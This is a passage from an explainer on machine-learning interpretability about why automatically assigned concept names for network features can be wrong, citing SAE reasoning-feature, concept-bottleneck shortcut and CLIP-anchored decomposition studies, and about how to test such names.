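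A name can also fit only a feature's strongest activations. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature for unusually pale staining in tissue samples. It may respond most strongly to empty slides, and a model shown only those slides could easily name it "blank image". Choosing examples from a wider range of activations gave better names for real tissue and satellite images.

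*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out some of the vaguest names by prompting a language model to mark down descriptions such as "things" or "important words". But in that step the model is given only text that activates the feature, so it could still accept "animal" for a feature that represents pets. The paper on *ANYBOTTLE*, another method that names concepts automatically, recommends that a person review the names before anyone relies on them for important decisions.

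A feature can also be named after a whole activity when it responds to a few words common in that activity. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined SAE features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Earlier researchers had taken this difference as a sign that such features represent reasoning. When Ma, Liang and colleagues inserted a few of the words each feature responds to most strongly, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning, 45 to 90 percent of the features became active, depending on the model and data.

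For the remaining features, a language model looked for counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. No feature passed both tests. This is a strict standard, since a determined search could probably find exceptions to most names, including useful ones. The word-insertion result is harder to dismiss because it didn't depend on such a search.

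Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty favors such cues. Suppose a word cue that always takes the same form activates one feature at 2, while the reasoning itself, which can take many forms, activates 100 features at 0.2 each. The two parts have the same length, since √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. If the penalty shrinks every activation by 0.3, stopping at zero, the cue's activation falls to 1.7 and the reasoning's activations all fall to zero.

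### Why accurate labels don't fix the names

Several meanings of a concept may predict the labels equally well, so training for label accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, illustrate this with a model that predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Its concepts are the digits, but its training data doesn't label them.

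Suppose the digits run from 0 to 3 and the model's final step already contains the correct rule. If a detector reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, the model still always gives the right answer. The same is true of any detector that reads even digits as even and odd digits as odd, or that reads every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even. There are 32 such detectors, and only one reads all the digits correctly. If the model must also learn the rule, there are many more wrong solutions. Bortolotti and colleagues counted about 100,000 with a handful of digits.

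Their experiments show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Say whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Without any concept labels, the same kind of bottleneck model learned the digits almost perfectly when trained on their sum, but hardly at all when trained on "odd" or "even" labels. The sum can take 19 values, so it gives far more information about the digits. Giving another model the correct rule for the odd-or-even task helped only partly, with a label F1 of 0.99 but a concept F1 of 0.43.

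Bortolotti and colleagues also proved that if a task has no shortcuts in which each true concept value always maps to the same learned value, every model that fits the data perfectly learns the intended concepts. The proof relies on certain assumptions about the data and the final step. The learned concepts can still come in any order and with their values relabeled, so someone has to compare them with labeled examples to name them correctly.

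Concept labels rule out many shortcuts, but a model may still fail on combinations it never saw in training. In one test, the training data included every pairing except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model trained with complete concept labels had a label F1 of 0.97 on the pairings it had seen and only 0.40 on the missing one. Its detectors had learned from correct labels, so the final step probably caused much of the error. When the researchers also trained that step on true digits and their correct answers, the model's label F1 on the missing pairing rose to 0.97.

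A second task that uses the same concepts can eliminate some wrong meanings. A model that also had to report the sum of the digits could no longer label every even digit as 0. In the lesion example, a second diagnosis task would help only if its labels depended on the ruler and not on the lighting.

### Choosing the names first

Most methods find directions in a network's activations and then look for names. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order. In their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, a language model first proposes 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP then scores each phrase at each place in an image, with a small red circle to mark the place. The method holds these scores fixed and looks for the directions that best reproduce the activations:

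A ≈ SWᵀ

Each row of A holds the classifier's activations at one place, the matching row of S holds the 25 phrase scores there, and W holds one direction per phrase. Other methods learn both S and W. For a new image, this method keeps W and finds the scores that best rebuild the activations, without using CLIP.

On 500 classes of ImageNet, the rebuilt activations preserved nearly all of the classifier's predictions, and the deletion score was 0.902. When the researchers let the method learn S instead of fixing it, the rebuilt activations preserved the predictions equally well, but the deletion score fell to 0.507. CLIP's maps therefore led to directions that mattered more to the classifier.

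These results test the fit, not whether the names are correct, because swapping two names after the fitting would leave every score the same. A control with maps for unrelated phrases would show how much of the improvement depends on what the phrases mean.

The method produces a map for each name, so readers can look for obvious mistakes. In the published examples, "maple neck" highlights the necks of electric guitars. But on skin lesions, "fluid filled" highlights a ring around the edge of a vascular lesion, and most concepts miss the interior, where dermatologists look for much of their evidence. The results were stranger on a vision transformer, a type of network that mixes information from the whole image at every layer. "Cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile, and "large ears" highlighted an elephant's entire head. These failures, which Akash and colleagues report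 openly, are a good reason to show the maps.

Meissen and colleagues test a proposed name by asking GPT-4.1 whether the named concept appears in images that weren't used to choose the name, then comparing its answers with the feature's activations. On concepts whose true names were known, automatically written names scored an F1 of 85.2 to 87.5 percent, close to the 88.2 percent for the true names. For SAE features, the best averages were about 67 to 71 percent, where guessing gives 50, so many of those names were only roughly right.

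The mislabeled ruler detector would pass even this test if the new images came from the same two hospitals. GPT-4.1 would check for a ruler and the detector would respond to white light, but their outputs would match on every image.

### Testing a name

The four possible photographs show what a test has to include:

| Ruler | Lighting | Score if the name is right | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
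| Yes | White | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yellow | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yellow | 1 | 0 |
| No | White | 0 | 1 |

The simplest way to test a name is to label new images. This reveals names that are too broad or too narrow, provided that the sample includes images on which the feature doesn't activate. But if nearly all of the images have both a ruler and white lighting, or neither, the labels can't show which of the two the feature detects. Methods that divide credit between correlated concepts, including ICON, also can't separate two concepts that always occur together.

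Another test uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the named concept. A researcher could photograph a lesion with and without a ruler under the same light. The ruler concept's score should drop from 1 to 0 when the ruler is removed, but here it would stay at 1. Ma and colleagues did the reverse with text, changing the words but not whether the text contained reasoning, so the activation of a true reasoning feature should have stayed about the same.

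Such pairs are harder to make when nobody can retake the photograph. Meissen and colleagues generated them with an image model and used them to help name concepts. The pairs raised the names' average F1 from 65.9 to 67.2 percent on faces, where the concepts were things like glasses and hats, but lowered it from 68.4 to 60.5 percent on tissue samples. Glasses are easy to remove from a picture of a face, but it's unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water.

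A researcher can also collect data in which the usual correlation no longer holds, as Bader and colleagues did with their altered birds. The proportion of each kind of photograph affects how often the lighting detector agrees with the ruler labels. If 98 percent of the photographs are of the first two kinds in the table and 1 percent are of each of the other two, the detector agrees 98 percent of the time, but with equal numbers of all four kinds, it agrees only half of the time.

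Training on more varied combinations of concepts makes wrong names less likely. Raman and colleagues found that detectors trained on a wider range of concept combinations gave more consistent scores to images with the same true concept value.

A balanced set of photographs can rule out only the alternative concepts that its designers thought to vary. If every ruler in the set has printed numbers, a detector of printed numbers will still pass as a detector of rulers.
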